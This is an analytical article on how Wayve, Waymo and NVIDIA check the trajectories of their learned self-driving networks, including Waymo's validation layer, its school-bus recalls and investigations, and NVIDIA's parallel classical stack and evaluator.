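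Kendall's examples of safe driving do point in that direction. In London fog, he says, the car slows to match how far it can see. At a turn with a blocked view, it edges forward until it can see, then completes the turn. He credits both habits to training with world models, networks that learn to predict how a scene will develop. Tesla uses a separate visibility monitor, but in Kendall's examples the caution comes from the driving network itself, so nobody has to choose a threshold for "too foggy". But if the network overestimates how far it can see, it will also drive too fast, and a passenger would get no warning.

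### What Wayve has disclosed

Wayve's system produces a plan that other software could inspect. Kendall describes the output as a trajectory, and Wayve (2026) announced at its London launch that riders can view the car's planned path on a screen. That display may be only a drawing for passengers, however, and isn't evidence that any program checks the path against obstacles.

Wayve has also trained its Lingo models to explain driving in words and answer questions about what looks risky. Kendall imagines regulators and engineers using them to diagnose the system's behaviour. Fortune (2023) reported at the launch of Lingo-1 that it was about 60% as accurate as a human and improving. In the Sequoia interview, Kendall says the public demonstrations ran on computers outside the car, and that only the next generation of in-car chips would be large enough to run the model on board. His account suggests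 that Lingo is mainly a tool for engineers. Even on board, it would be a questionable safety check, because a fluent explanation can be wrong about why the network acted.

Wayve has been more open about testing. It ran a government-funded project called DriveSafeAI with WMG, a department of the University of Warwick. According to Connected Automated Driving's *Building confidence in AI-based AV ecosystem* (2024), the project had four pillars: scenario generation, architecture, model evaluation and simulator validation. The last two cover how well the driver performs and whether a simulator's results can be trusted.

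One result is OASISS, a framework for testing developers' datasets. It starts from the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a car is supposed to drive. If that domain includes rain, darkness and cyclists, 10,000 test clips are not much use when only three show a cyclist on a wet night. The University of Warwick's *Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework* (2025) calls OASISS "system-agnostic" and reports that a WMG professor presented it to the United Nations body that works on vehicle regulation. Zenzic, which helps deliver the government's self-driving programme, says the project's methods suit modular systems with separate AI components as well as Wayve's network.

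A carmaker could therefore test Wayve's driver without knowing what is inside it. But unless the tests also recorded interventions, the carmaker could not tell from a good result whether the network drove well or a checker corrected it.

Simulation has to supply much of the safety evidence. Wayve's GAIA models generate driving scenes, including ones the car has never encountered, such as snow combined with crowds. Kendall says in NVIDIA's *AV 2.0, the Next Big Wayve in Self-Driving Cars* that this will "play a huge role in both learning and validating" the performance that safe deployment needs. Speaking with Sequoia, he was more cautious. He named measurement as one of the areas that still need major progress, including a simulator that closes the gap with the real world, and agreed with the saying that anyone with a perfect simulator would already have solved self-driving. This complicates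 the safety case, because the developer needs trustworthy simulated evidence before the simulator is perfect.

In one job advert, Wayve sought someone to lead the "functional safety concept" of its driving system and design a framework for the safety case of a machine-learned driver. So the company was treating Kendall's two kinds of safety as engineering work with a person in charge. The advert doesn't show what that person built.

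Kendall's interview and the London announcement leave the main questions about the running car unanswered:

- Does the network report objects and free space while it drives, and does any other program use those reports?
- Does anything limit the planned motion, such as a minimum gap to the car in front?
- If a monitor rejects a plan, what does the car do instead?
- How often do the supervisors take over, and for what reasons?

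The most specific public hint of something beside the network is still the box that Understanding AI noticed on Wayve's architecture diagram.

### Who supplies the checker when the driver is licensed

Tesla builds the car, the chips and the driver, so it would also build any checker. Wayve wants to supply the driver for as many of the world's 90 million new cars a year as it can. Kendall says more than 99% of the cost and effort goes into one base model, which Wayve then adapts to each customer's sensors and chips. Shirouzu reports that the system works with a wide range of sensors and chips.

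A checker is harder to share between cars because it depends on the vehicle. The 40-metre gap in the earlier RSS example is for a rear car that can always brake at 4 m/s². A heavier vehicle that can be relied on to brake at only 3.5 m/s² would need about 48 metres. The carmaker knows its brakes, tyres and loads, and Kendall expects carmakers that move to "eyes-off" driving, where the person in the driver's seat doesn't have to watch the road, to be able to take liability for the drive. A company that carries the liability has a strong reason to want its own veto.

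The clearest published arrangement is with the chipmaker Qualcomm. In March 2026, Qualcomm (2026) announced a package for carmakers that combines Wayve's driver, running on Snapdragon Ride chips, with Qualcomm's own Active Safety software, which is already in use in cars. Qualcomm says its platform has a safety-certified architecture with redundancy, real-time monitoring and "secure system isolation", which normally means that a fault in one program can't corrupt another. These are standard functional safety measures. In the same announcement, Kendall calls Wayve's software the intelligence layer and says it will run "alongside" the Active Safety stack. Qualcomm therefore seems to cover much of the protection against broken parts, while Wayve remains responsible for the quality of the driving decisions.

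Qualcomm doesn't give enough detail to tell whether Active Safety counts as a checker. If it is just emergency braking, it would usually act only in the last second or two before a collision, and it would not reject a plan to run a red light at an empty junction. Qualcomm also doesn't say what its monitoring covers, which could be the health of the chips or whether the trajectory is sensible.

It also doesn't specify which system takes priority when the two disagree. For example, Wayve's driver might start to squeeze past a parked van when the Active Safety software calls for braking. If braking always takes priority, Qualcomm's software is the final check, and its false interventions will look to the customer like bad driving by Wayve. If the Wayve driver can suppress the braking, the car loses an independent defence when the two disagree. Kendall says that carmakers want a driving personality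 to match their brand. A more assertive personality would cause more of these conflicts. Since Qualcomm lets carmakers customize the package, the carmaker may end up setting the priority rule, which could differ between two models with the same software.

Nissan, Wayve's best-known customer, has signed a production deal to put the technology into a broad range of vehicles, according to Eclipse, an investor in Wayve. The next version of ProPILOT, Nissan's driver-assistance system, is to combine Wayve's driver with Nissan's own lidar-based perception. Nissan could use the lidar to check Wayve's trajectory against obstacles that the cameras had missed. It would then own both the checker and the data the checker relies on.

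The lidar could equally feed Wayve's network as one more input. Kendall says that Wayve trains its model on every combination of cameras, radar and lidar, and he values the extra sensors for redundancy and for detecting hazards that cameras can't see. The learned driver would probably improve, but nothing independent would check its plan. Nissan's chief executive, Ivan Espinosa, doesn't specify how the lidar will be used in his statement for Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, another investor, where he speaks of advancing autonomous driving "through scalable end‑to‑end AI". Because ProPILOT is a driver-assistance system, the human driver remains the fallback in either design.

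### London, with a driver in the seat

Wayve can't rely on a carmaker in the same way for its robotaxis. On 3 September 2026 it began carrying paying Uber passengers in London in Ford Mustang Mach-Es, with a trained supervisor in every car. Driving Vision News (2026), which rode in one of the cars, described cameras and radar, a rack of NVIDIA-based computers under the boot floor, and an aim of altering the original vehicle as little as possible. Ford's emergency braking might therefore still work while Wayve's software drives, but it might not. Ford isn't listed as a partner in the launch announcement, so Wayve would most likely have to supply any trajectory checker itself. Uber requires every autonomous vehicle on its network to meet its safety guidelines, and in another job advert Wayve sought a manager to align its robotaxi safety case with partners' requirements.

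Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, gives a legal reason for the supervisors. London's transport authority licensed the cars as private hire vehicles, which requires a human to sit in the driver's seat, stay ready to intervene and remain legally responsible for the whole journey. A separate permit scheme has allowed driverless passenger trials since 15 May, but no operator in London had completed the scheme's first stage by early September.

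The law currently requires someone in the driver's seat, but Wayve also has its own reasons for keeping a person there. Kaity Fischer, a Wayve executive, told CNN that supervised rides let the company "build a safety case" before it removes the drivers, and that it has no strict timeline for doing so (Ziady, 2026, *Uber and Wayve team up to launch driverless cars in London*). During a demonstration on 1 September, an operator briefly took back control at an intersection near Big Ben. Fischer responded that this is exactly why Wayve starts with safety operators (The Straits Times, *Uber, Wayve launch London's first robotaxi service*). In a driverless car, the network would have to avoid whatever worried the operator, or other software would have to detect it in time and have a safe manoeuvre ready.

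Supervised driving builds evidence slowly. To be 95% confident that a particular dangerous failure happens less than once in a million kilometres, Wayve would have to drive about three million kilometres without one, because at a rate of exactly one per million the chance of seeing none over that distance is about 5%. The company had authorization for 15 supervised cars in September. If each covered 200 kilometres a day, driving that distance would take 1,000 days, or 150 days with a fleet of 100. Kendall says that Wayve updates its models month on month, so the network would change before either test ended. If a separate checker stayed the same while the driving network changed, more of the evidence about the checker would remain valid, which was a large part of the appeal of Simplex.

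When the service opened, neither Wayve nor Uber could give a date for rides without a supervisor. Waymo told the news agency AFP that it intends to carry passengers in London with nobody behind the wheel by the end of 2026, if the government approves.

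## Waymo: a learned driver whose every trajectory is validated

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and now belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Its robotaxis already carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, as Wayve hopes to do, and by August 2026 they had driven more than 200 million miles that way. Waymo has disclosed more than Tesla or Wayve about the safeguards around its learned driver. It says that a separate layer of onboard software checks every trajectory the learned driver proposes.

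### Two descriptions of the same scene

Waymo explained the design in a December 2025 post, *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, which Jones (2025) covered for Semafor in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*. The post centres on one large network, the Waymo Foundation Model.

Waymo's network passes two descriptions of the scene from one part to the next, whereas the modular planner got only a box for the braking van. The first description is an embedding, a list of numbers whose meaning the network learns in training, which can include information about the van's brake lights if that helps. The second is explicit and consists of objects, their attributes and a road graph, which records the lanes and how they connect. Engineers train all the parts together, and corrections flow back from the driving output to the first layers, as in Tesla's network.

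Two components interpret the sensor data. The faster one fuses camera, lidar and radar data over time. The slower one, meant for rare scenes, is a vision-language model, a network that processes images and text together, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini. For example, if a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane past it is clear, a car relying on geometry alone would drive past, whereas this model can prompt it to turn around. A third component, the World Decoder, uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do, draw a detailed map and generate trajectories for the car. It also produces "signals for trajectory validation".

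The full network is too big to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller copies with much the same structure to imitate it. The validation layer verifies the trajectories that the onboard copy generates.

By Guan and colleagues' definition, this is an end-to-end system. Understanding AI argues that the whole industry, including Waymo, is moving towards end-to-end designs. Waymo and its rivals therefore disagree less about how to train a driver than about what checks to apply to its output.

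### Why Waymo calls the layer non-negotiable

In August 2026 Waymo used the design to argue against its competitors. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, it calls the validation layer "non-negotiable for safely scaling at L4" (Level 4), because people can't easily understand how a network reaches a decision when it turns raw pixels directly into steering commands.

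Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, gave a second reason in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*. Even the best models hallucinate, he said, and a car can't hit refresh. A Waymo has no supervising driver, so something on board has to catch a mistake before the car acts on it.

A checker can stop a hallucinated path without anyone knowing why the network produced it, but it doesn't make the network easier to understand. Waymo's black-box argument fits the 2016 NVIDIA network better than it fits the companies Axios names as Waymo's rivals, because Tesla's and Wayve's networks both produce outputs that other software could inspect. But neither company has shown that a program on board uses those outputs to block bad plans, so Waymo's criticism may be fair on that point.

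Thirumalai also told Axios that Waymo had tried purely end-to-end systems and that they fell below its safety bar for a service of its size. In *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?*, a Waymo spokesperson had told Yoshida much the same. Waymo hasn't published the comparison, so outsiders don't know which models it tested, what the bar was or how far the models fell short.

Waymo has described a pure end-to-end research model called EMMA. *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model* (Mathews, 2025) reports that EMMA needs a lot of computation, handles only a few image frames at a time and uses neither lidar nor radar. These limitations are separate from the lack of a checker, so if the systems that missed the bar resembled EMMA, they may have failed because they lacked lidar. To support the claim about checkers, Waymo would have to test the same driver and sensors with and without the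 validation layer.

Axios points out that the standards Waymo wants for the industry favour a company with 15 years of testing behind it. This commercial interest makes the missing comparison more important, but it doesn't make Waymo's argument wrong. Few companies have driven enough without a human driver to find out whether the argument is right.

### How separate the layer is

In August 2026, Waymo described its validation layer as both independent and "AI-based". The company said the layer checks plans against hard physical constraints and traffic laws, using techniques such as reinforcement learning (training by reward and penalty) and reasoning inspired by generative AI. The layer acts as a "hard backstop" if a plan would break a limit or risk a collision.

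Some of the validation could be ordinary arithmetic. Whether a car at 20 m/s can take a given bend without sliding depends on the speed, the curvature and the grip of the tyres. Other parts need judgement, such as predicting whether an oncoming driver will yield, and a learned component may do this better than a formula. But Sha's case for Simplex rested on a checker simple enough for somebody to verify. A learned checker loses part of that advantage and, like the learned driver it checks, can be wrong in ways nobody listed.

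A second doubt is that the World Decoder generates both the trajectories and the signals used to validate them. If those signals are only objects and lanes, the validation layer does its own check, but on a description of the scene produced by the driver's network. If they are scores, such as an estimated chance of collision for each path, the network is partly evaluating its own trajectories. Waymo doesn't specify which signals the layer receives, or whether it also receives lidar or radar data that hasn't passed through the main network.

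A validation layer that uses only the main network's object list would miss whatever that network misses. Waymo's mix of sensors makes the network less likely to miss an object completely than it would be with cameras alone, but it doesn't by itself give the validation layer an independent source of detections.

Waymo also doesn't publish how often the layer intervenes, or whether it then corrects the plan, picks another one or stops the car. In October 2025 the fleet was driving about two million miles a week. One needless override every 10,000 miles would have meant 200 a week, enough for passengers and other drivers to notice. A very low rate could result from either a good driver or a lax checker. Outsiders would learn most from the rate right after a software update, when a sudden jump would show that the driver had got worse and that the layer was catching at least some of the new mistakes.

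### The school buses

Waymo released such an update in August 2025. The mistakes that followed involved the law on stopping for school buses. Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and Texas also requires them to remain stopped. This law looks easy to check, because a checker needs only to detect that the vehicle is a school bus with its signals on and then require the car to wait.

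On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo came out of a side street in Atlanta, to the right of a stopped school bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, passing near students who were getting off, and continued along the other side past the extended stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October and thought other cases were highly likely, given the fleet's mileage.

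The school district in Austin, Texas, has cameras on all 519 of its buses. It had documented 19 illegal passes by Waymo vehicles by 24 November, when an NHTSA official wrote to the company about them (Topka (2025), *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). According to *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025), the district told CBS News that there had been a twentieth citation by 1 December, and schools in Atlanta knew of six cases. None of the passes in Austin ended in a collision.

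Waymo explained the behavior in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed on 10 December to recall the software in 3,067 vehicles. Its cars already had a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The August update, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the path.

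In the cases Waymo describes, the car had detected the bus and was already yielding to it, so the error was in the learned driver's plan. A checker has its best chance of catching this kind of error. Waymo doesn't mention the validation layer in the recall report or explain why nothing blocked the plan.

The layer may not have enforced this law yet. In December 2025 Waymo wrote only that the layer verifies trajectories, and the explicit claim about traffic laws comes from August 2026. According to the recall report, the sensors a car uses to avoid collisions were still fully working while it drove past a bus. This fits the explanation, since a layer that checked only for collisions would have let a car pass a bus when the road beside it was empty. But it is weak evidence, because a manufacturer has an obvious incentive to include such a remark in a recall report.

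The layer may instead have included the law with an exception for clearing the way, since drivers are supposed to move aside for some vehicles. If the exception relied on the same prediction that led to the driver's error, one wrong prediction about the bus would have made both fail, a common-cause failure even though every sensor worked. Or the layer may never have received the information that the lights were flashing.

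Waymo's fix put staying stopped for a school bus with active signals ahead of clearing the way. The company doesn't say whether it changed the driver, the validation layer or both. Its account of the discovery suggests that the layer raised no useful alarm. Waymo found the first known case through field monitoring, and its engineers identified the cause in October while analysing a rise in passes.

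### After the fix

Waymo installed the fix between 5 and 17 November 2025, but the violations continued. The Austin district's lawyer counted five after Waymo announced the update in a letter on 5 November, though some of those cars may still have been running the old software. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026) lists violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, which the old software can't explain. By then the district's total was 24.

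The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school, but Waymo declined. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses of different makes for a four-hour test in a car park. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed, and that some of the cars didn't stop at all before passing (*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). Those cases don't fit Waymo's explanation very well, since it concerns cars that were stopping or had stopped.

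The best-documented case after the fix occurred on 12 January. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus loading students in Austin. The car sent Waymo's remote assistance staff a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

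This failure was different from the one in the recall. The fix may have worked as intended, since the car did stop and, as far as the NTSB describes, didn't leave to clear the bus's path. The software was apparently uncertain whether the bus's signals were active, and without that information it can't reliably apply a rule about active signals. Waymo could have the validation layer treat an uncertain signal as active and wait, though the car might then spend a few minutes behind a bus that is only parked. The layer would also have to overrule a human agent, which conflicts with the remote agents' role of getting cars moving when the software is too cautious. In December 2025, Waymo's cars froze and blocked traffic in San Francisco when a power failure put out the traffic lights, according to *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026). Whether the validation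 layer played any part in that is unknown.

On 3 December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo to explain the decisions behind each violation and to provide the path the car had planned (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). The request doesn't mention the validation layer by name, but a full answer would show whether that layer had approved those paths. The NTSB's investigation is still open and now includes another illegal pass of a school bus, on 25 March 2026 (Audacy, *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*, 2026). The safety specialist Philip Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months (Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*).

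On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Opening the query doesn't mean the agency has found that the recall fix failed. NHTSA says that most of the incidents it has identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, and that it wants to find out what caused them, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo says it has had no citations since March. The number of incidents is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

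Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, has said he is confident that its cars behave better around school buses than human drivers do. That may be true, but a fair comparison requires knowing how many times Waymo's cars met a stopped bus, a figure NHTSA has requested. Waymo accounts for only 24 of the more than 7,000 stop-arm violations Austin has issued, but it also has far fewer cars on the road. Beating the average driver is a reasonable target for a learned driver, but it is too low for a hard backstop, which is meant to make certain violations nearly impossible.

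Two other recalls in 2026 show where such a backstop could help and where it couldn't. In one, a Waymo on a faster road could detect a flooded lane that it might not be able to cross, and slow down without stopping (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026)). As in the first school-bus cases, the car had already detected what a rule would have needed to intervene. In the other recall, cars could enter closed freeway construction zones and keep driving at speed. Waymo's planned remedy includes teaching the software to detect when it is in such a zone, according to NHTSA. If the software failed to detect the zone, a checker that relied on the software would have missed it too.

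### What the crash record can't separate

Waymo says its cars have 80% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers and 91% fewer with serious injuries, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*.

These figures reflect everything Waymo does, including its sensors, maps, remote staff and choice of streets, so they don't show how much the validation layer contributes. Suppose human drivers would have had 100 serious crashes over some distance and Waymo's cars had nine. The layer prevented one crash if the learned driver would have had ten on its own, but 51 if it would have had 60. The reported reduction would be 91% in both cases. Waymo could estimate the layer's contribution by simulating what would have happened if each rejected trajectory had been allowed, though the answer would depend on how realistically the simulated traffic reacts.

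The crash record also omits most of the violations that a traffic-law check is meant to prevent. If a car illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone, those miles still count as crash-free.

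## NVIDIA: an end-to-end stack and a classical stack in parallel

NVIDIA sells carmakers a complete driving system, DRIVE AV, and the chips that run it. DRIVE AV runs two driving stacks in parallel, whereas Waymo puts a validation layer after its learned driver. An end-to-end network plans the car's path, while a modular stack, which NVIDIA calls the classical stack, processes the same scene and makes its own plan. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, says a "policy and safety evaluator" decides when the car should fall back on the classical stack.

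The first car with the system is the Mercedes-Benz CLA, which can drive from one address to another through a city. According to TechInformed (2026), Huang expected it on American roads in the first quarter of 2026, while NVIDIA promised it only by the end of the year. NVIDIA calls the car "Level 2++", which doesn't exist on SAE's scale. It is a Level 2 car, and the driver stays responsible throughout.

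### What runs in the CLA

The car has 10 cameras, five radars, 12 ultrasonic sensors, no lidar and a single NVIDIA Orin chip, according to Quartz, whose reporter rode in one in San Francisco.

The learned half breaks the sensor data into tokens, the units that language models also work with, and outputs a trajectory, according to Ksenia Se, who interviewed Ali Kani, a vice president in NVIDIA's automotive business, during a similar ride for the newsletter Turing Post. The classical half probably descends from the modular software described in NVIDIA's 2025 safety report. In that software, the planning module generates a set of trajectories and scores them to find the best one.

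The classical stack contains more than 20 neural networks, so "classical" refers to how engineers divided up the job. It can fail to detect a pedestrian for the same sort of reason as an end-to-end model, but it still produces a readable list of objects, which makes its mistakes easier to trace.

NVIDIA is less clear about what the learned half consists of. In January 2026, Huang told an audience that Alpamayo, NVIDIA's new family of driving models, is trained "from camera-in to actuation-out", according to Axios' *ChatGPT moment for physical AI* (2026). On its product page, NVIDIA says it deploys Alpamayo on the end-to-end stack. But The Week's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang launches Alpamayo, new AI platform for self‑driving cars* (2026) describes Alpamayo as a "teacher" that stays in the cloud, with smaller versions eventually meant to run in the car.

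The two accounts are consistent if the CLA runs a small network that learned by imitating a large one, much as Waymo's cars do. Alpamayo 1.5, one of the versions NVIDIA has released openly, has about 10 billion parameters and needs at least 24 gigabytes of graphics memory. In a disclaimer that Se cites, NVIDIA warns that the open model is not a full driving stack and lacks redundant safety mechanisms. NVIDIA doesn't give the size of the version in the car or say how much of the large network's ability it kept, so Alpamayo's published scores are a poor guide to how the CLA drives.

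### Who decides between the stacks

Huang said in January that if the system isn't very confident about a situation, the evaluator decides that "we go back to a simpler, safer guardrail system". He also listed the evaluator as a separate part of the stack, alongside Alpamayo and the classical tools, according to Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* (2026).

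Kani's example for Se sounds more like a veto. The end-to-end model might detect a gap in traffic and plan a right turn at a red light where a sign forbids it. The classical stack enforces the sign by blocking the turn.

A third version comes from an NVIDIA video in which Sarah Tariq, who runs the company's driving software, demonstrates the car. According to VideoToBlog's *Navigating San Francisco*, a machine-written text of the video, both stacks propose trajectories and a final module picks the one that best meets safety and comfort constraints. The text may misstate what Tariq said, so it is weaker evidence than Huang's own words.

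The car's behavior at Kani's red light would depend on which of these mechanisms it used. Suppose the learned driver is fully confident that the gap is big enough. A switch based only on confidence would let it turn. A veto would stop it, and the car would fall back on waiting at the line. A module that picks the best trajectory would stop it only if breaking the rule carried more weight in the scoring than a smooth ride. If Kani's account is right, confidence can't be the evaluator's only input unless a separate check on traffic rules also runs. A combination of mechanisms is the most likely design, but NVIDIA hasn't confirmed one.

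NVIDIA also hasn't explained what "confident" means. Quartz reports that the system runs ten quick simulations of what happens next for every input, and the car commits to a move when eight of them agree. If that is accurate, the evaluator could use their level of agreement to measure confidence. Disagreement would be a sensible reason to hand over, but agreement is weak evidence of safety, because if the network fails to notice a lorry, all ten simulations could agree on a path that hits it.

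During a drive with Xinzhou Wu, who leads NVIDIA's automotive work, Huang said of Alpamayo that "we don't know what it can't do", and that this is why the classical stack matters so much (Hawkins, 2026, *Nvidia's head of autonomous driving opens up about his plan*). But a network that has reached a limit nobody knows about may still be confident, and a switch based on confidence would then leave the network in control.

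None of these accounts includes the evaluator's threshold or how often the classical stack takes over. It is also unclear whether the evaluator is a learned model and what the car does if the classical plan is unsafe too.

### Two meanings of "Halos"

NVIDIA uses the name Halos in two senses, which adds to the confusion. In March 2025 the company launched Halos as the name for its whole automotive safety programme, including chips, software, simulation tools and a laboratory that inspects partners' products. Kani, talking to Se, used the same word for the classical guardrails beside the end-to-end model. Se notes that the two uses are related but not identical.

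Since June 2026, NVIDIA has used the name Halos Applications for guardrails in the narrower sense. In a post on robotaxis, it divides its new Halos operating system into layers. Halos Core is the operating system itself, which keeps a fault in one program from reaching the vehicle's controls. The guardrails in Halos Applications consist of "deterministic, rule-based functions", a perception component, and active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. Deterministic functions always give the same output for the same input, which makes them easier to test. But if perception places a lorry 20 metres too far away, a deterministic rule will make the same mistake every time it gets that input.

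The Halos Safety Evaluation Framework is a set of tools and guidelines for testing a driving system with recordings and simulation. Despite the similar name, it is separate from Huang's evaluator, which chooses between trajectories on the road.

A carmaker could therefore truthfully say that its cars use Halos even if it bought only the chips and the operating system and runs non-NVIDIA driving software on them. Only the narrow sense of the name implies that a classical stack checks the learned one.

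### What the assessors certified

NVIDIA often mentions certification, and independent German assessors have indeed approved several of its products and processes.

| Assessor | What it assessed | Against what |
|---|---|---|
| TÜV SÜD | DriveOS 6.0, the operating system | ISO 26262, ASIL D |
| TÜV SÜD | Core development processes | ISO 26262, ASIL D |
| TÜV SÜD | Orin chip | ISO 26262, ASIL D for systematic faults and ASIL B for random ones |
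| TÜV SÜD | Cybersecurity engineering process | ISO 21434 |
| TÜV Rheinland | DRIVE AV | UN safety requirements for complex electronic systems |
| TÜV Rheinland | Safety planning and test strategy for the Level 4 system | ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 |

ISO 26262 is the car industry's standard for functional safety, and ASIL D is its strictest level. A certificate for the operating system is therefore good evidence that a crashed program won't disable the brakes, but not that the car will make a good decision behind a parked lorry. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed, but here TÜV Rheinland applied it only to NVIDIA's plans for managing and testing the safety of its Level 4 system, as Topan, Anand and colleagues explain in *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*.

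The UN assessment is the only one in the table that concerns DRIVE AV as it exists, and NVIDIA does not say what the assessors examined or found. On its product page, NVIDIA calls the classical half a "safety-certified perception and planning stack" without naming a certifier or a standard. Its 2025 safety report lists no such certificate. NVIDIA may have obtained one later, or the phrase may refer loosely to the UN assessment and the certified operating system underneath.

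### The Safety Force Field

NVIDIA was once more precise about what a check should compute. In 2019 it introduced the Safety Force Field, a mathematical rule similar to Mobileye's RSS. Each road user has a safety procedure, such as braking to a stop, and a claim to the stretch of road it would sweep through during that procedure. Two road users are in danger when their claims overlap at the same moment. The rule then requires each of them to avoid making the overlap worse.

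For example, two cars approach each other head-on, both at 10 m/s, and each can brake at 4 m/s². Each needs 10² / 8 = 12.5 metres to stop. When the cars are 40 metres apart, their claims don't touch. At 25 metres the claims meet, and both cars have to start braking. A real system would also add distance for its reaction time.

An older edition of NVIDIA's *Self-Driving Safety Report* contains a software diagram with a box labelled "Behavior (SFF)" among the planning functions of the modular stack. At that time the SFF rule was part of the only driving stack, because there was no end-to-end stack for it to supervise.

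It is unclear whether the Safety Force Field is still in use. In *NVIDIA's L2++ to L4 strategy*, the engineering firm Spyrosoft claims that it is, with an arbiter choosing between the two stacks' trajectories and the Safety Force Field setting a hard outer limit on both. That would be a sensible design, but NVIDIA's announcements of the CLA and the Halos operating system don't mention the rule, and a supplier's blog is weak evidence for a component that would be so important. Topan and colleagues describe test software that uses a related idea, "reachability", which is a calculation of where vehicles could get to, to work out which obstacles are relevant to safety in a recorded or simulated drive.

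### The lorry and the centre line

The hardest problem with running the two stacks in parallel is that the end-to-end stack was added because the classical one wasn't good enough. Some driving decisions are cumbersome to specify by hand, and VideoToBlog's text includes among them when to nudge around a parked truck and when to wait. If the classical stack has the final say on such a decision, the weaker stack can overrule the stronger one.

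Suppose a lorry has double-parked on a two-way street. To pass it, the car must cross the centre line and travel 40 metres, which takes 5 seconds at 8 m/s. An oncoming bus is 90 metres away and travelling at 10 m/s. The bus driver has begun to slow down to let the car through, and the learned policy, which was trained on many examples of human drivers responding to this, proposes to go.

Whether the classical stack accepts the pass depends on what it assumes about the bus. If the bus brakes at 2 m/s², it will stop after 25 metres. With a margin of 10 metres, the car then needs 75 metres of road, and the checker accepts the pass. If the checker assumes that the bus will keep its current speed, the bus will cover 50 metres and the car needs 100. If the checker also allows for the bus accelerating at 2 m/s², the car needs 125 metres. Under the last two assumptions, the checker rejects a manoeuvre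 that most drivers would make. The rejection could be correct, because the bus may only be slowing for a speed bump.

How the system chooses between the two stacks matters more in this scene than at the red light. A flat ban on crossing the centre line would leave the car stuck until the lorry drove away. A rule with an exception for obstructions would work only if the classical perception recognized that the lorry was parked and not queuing for a traffic light. A final module that scores both plans would need a penalty for crossing the line, and Elluswamy says nobody can set such penalties in advance. If the evaluator switches to the classical stack whenever the learned driver is unsure, it will do so mostly in unusual scenes, where a hand-written planner is likely to be weakest.

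If the classical stack judges imperfectly, a smaller share of its rejections is also justified as the learned driver improves. Suppose one in 1,000 passes the learned driver proposes is unsafe, and the classical stack rejects nine out of ten unsafe passes but also one in 20 safe ones. Over 10,000 proposed passes, it stops nine unsafe ones and about 500 safe ones, so fewer than one rejection in 50 is justified. If the learned driver becomes ten times safer and the classical stack stays the same, fewer than one rejection in 500 is justified.

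Those 500 needless rejections may still be worth it, because most of them only delay the car a few seconds behind a lorry, while each of the nine could have been a head-on crash. But the harm depends on how the car responds to a rejection. Topan and colleagues give an illustrative target of one false emergency braking at high speed in 10,000 hours. In that time, a car that met two double-parked vehicles an hour would meet 20,000, and the judge in the example would reject about 1,000 safe passes. That would be annoying if the car waited each time, but dangerous if it braked hard.

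Waiting is nearly always safe before the car pulls out, but two seconds later the car is beside the lorry in the oncoming lane, where stopping may be the worst option. In Sha's Simplex design, the simple controller must be able to take over from any state that the checker permits. By that standard, the classical stack must approve the pass before the car crosses the line, and from then on it must be ready to complete the pass or back out. NVIDIA doesn't say whether its classical stack can do this.

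NVIDIA's design can reasonably be defended, because a stack that can't plan a smooth pass may still measure distance and speed accurately enough to judge a gap. If the classical stack checks only collision distances and clear prohibitions, its weaker driving does little harm. NVIDIA's classical stack is also a full planner developed over years, so it may be able to pass the lorry itself, though less smoothly. The objection is strongest if the evaluator compares the plans for overall quality, as VideoToBlog's text suggests it does.

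### What the rides and the award measure

The car can evidently pass parked vehicles. Quartz's reporter watched it come to a stopped delivery van while a bus approached and pedestrians crossed. The car waited, then moved smoothly left around the van. Hawkins describes a 22-minute video of Huang's ride with Wu, in which the car gets past double-parked cars and construction sites. NVIDIA says the driver never had to take over, though the video is edited. NVIDIA staff have also told reporters that human takeovers are about as frequent as with Tesla's system.

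NVIDIA arranged or measured all of these supervised drives, and nobody reported which stack was in control at any moment. Se noticed some ghost braking, brief hesitation and too much politeness. An overcautious classical stack could cause all three, but so could a learned driver trained on careful humans. A log of the evaluator's decisions would show which stack was responsible.

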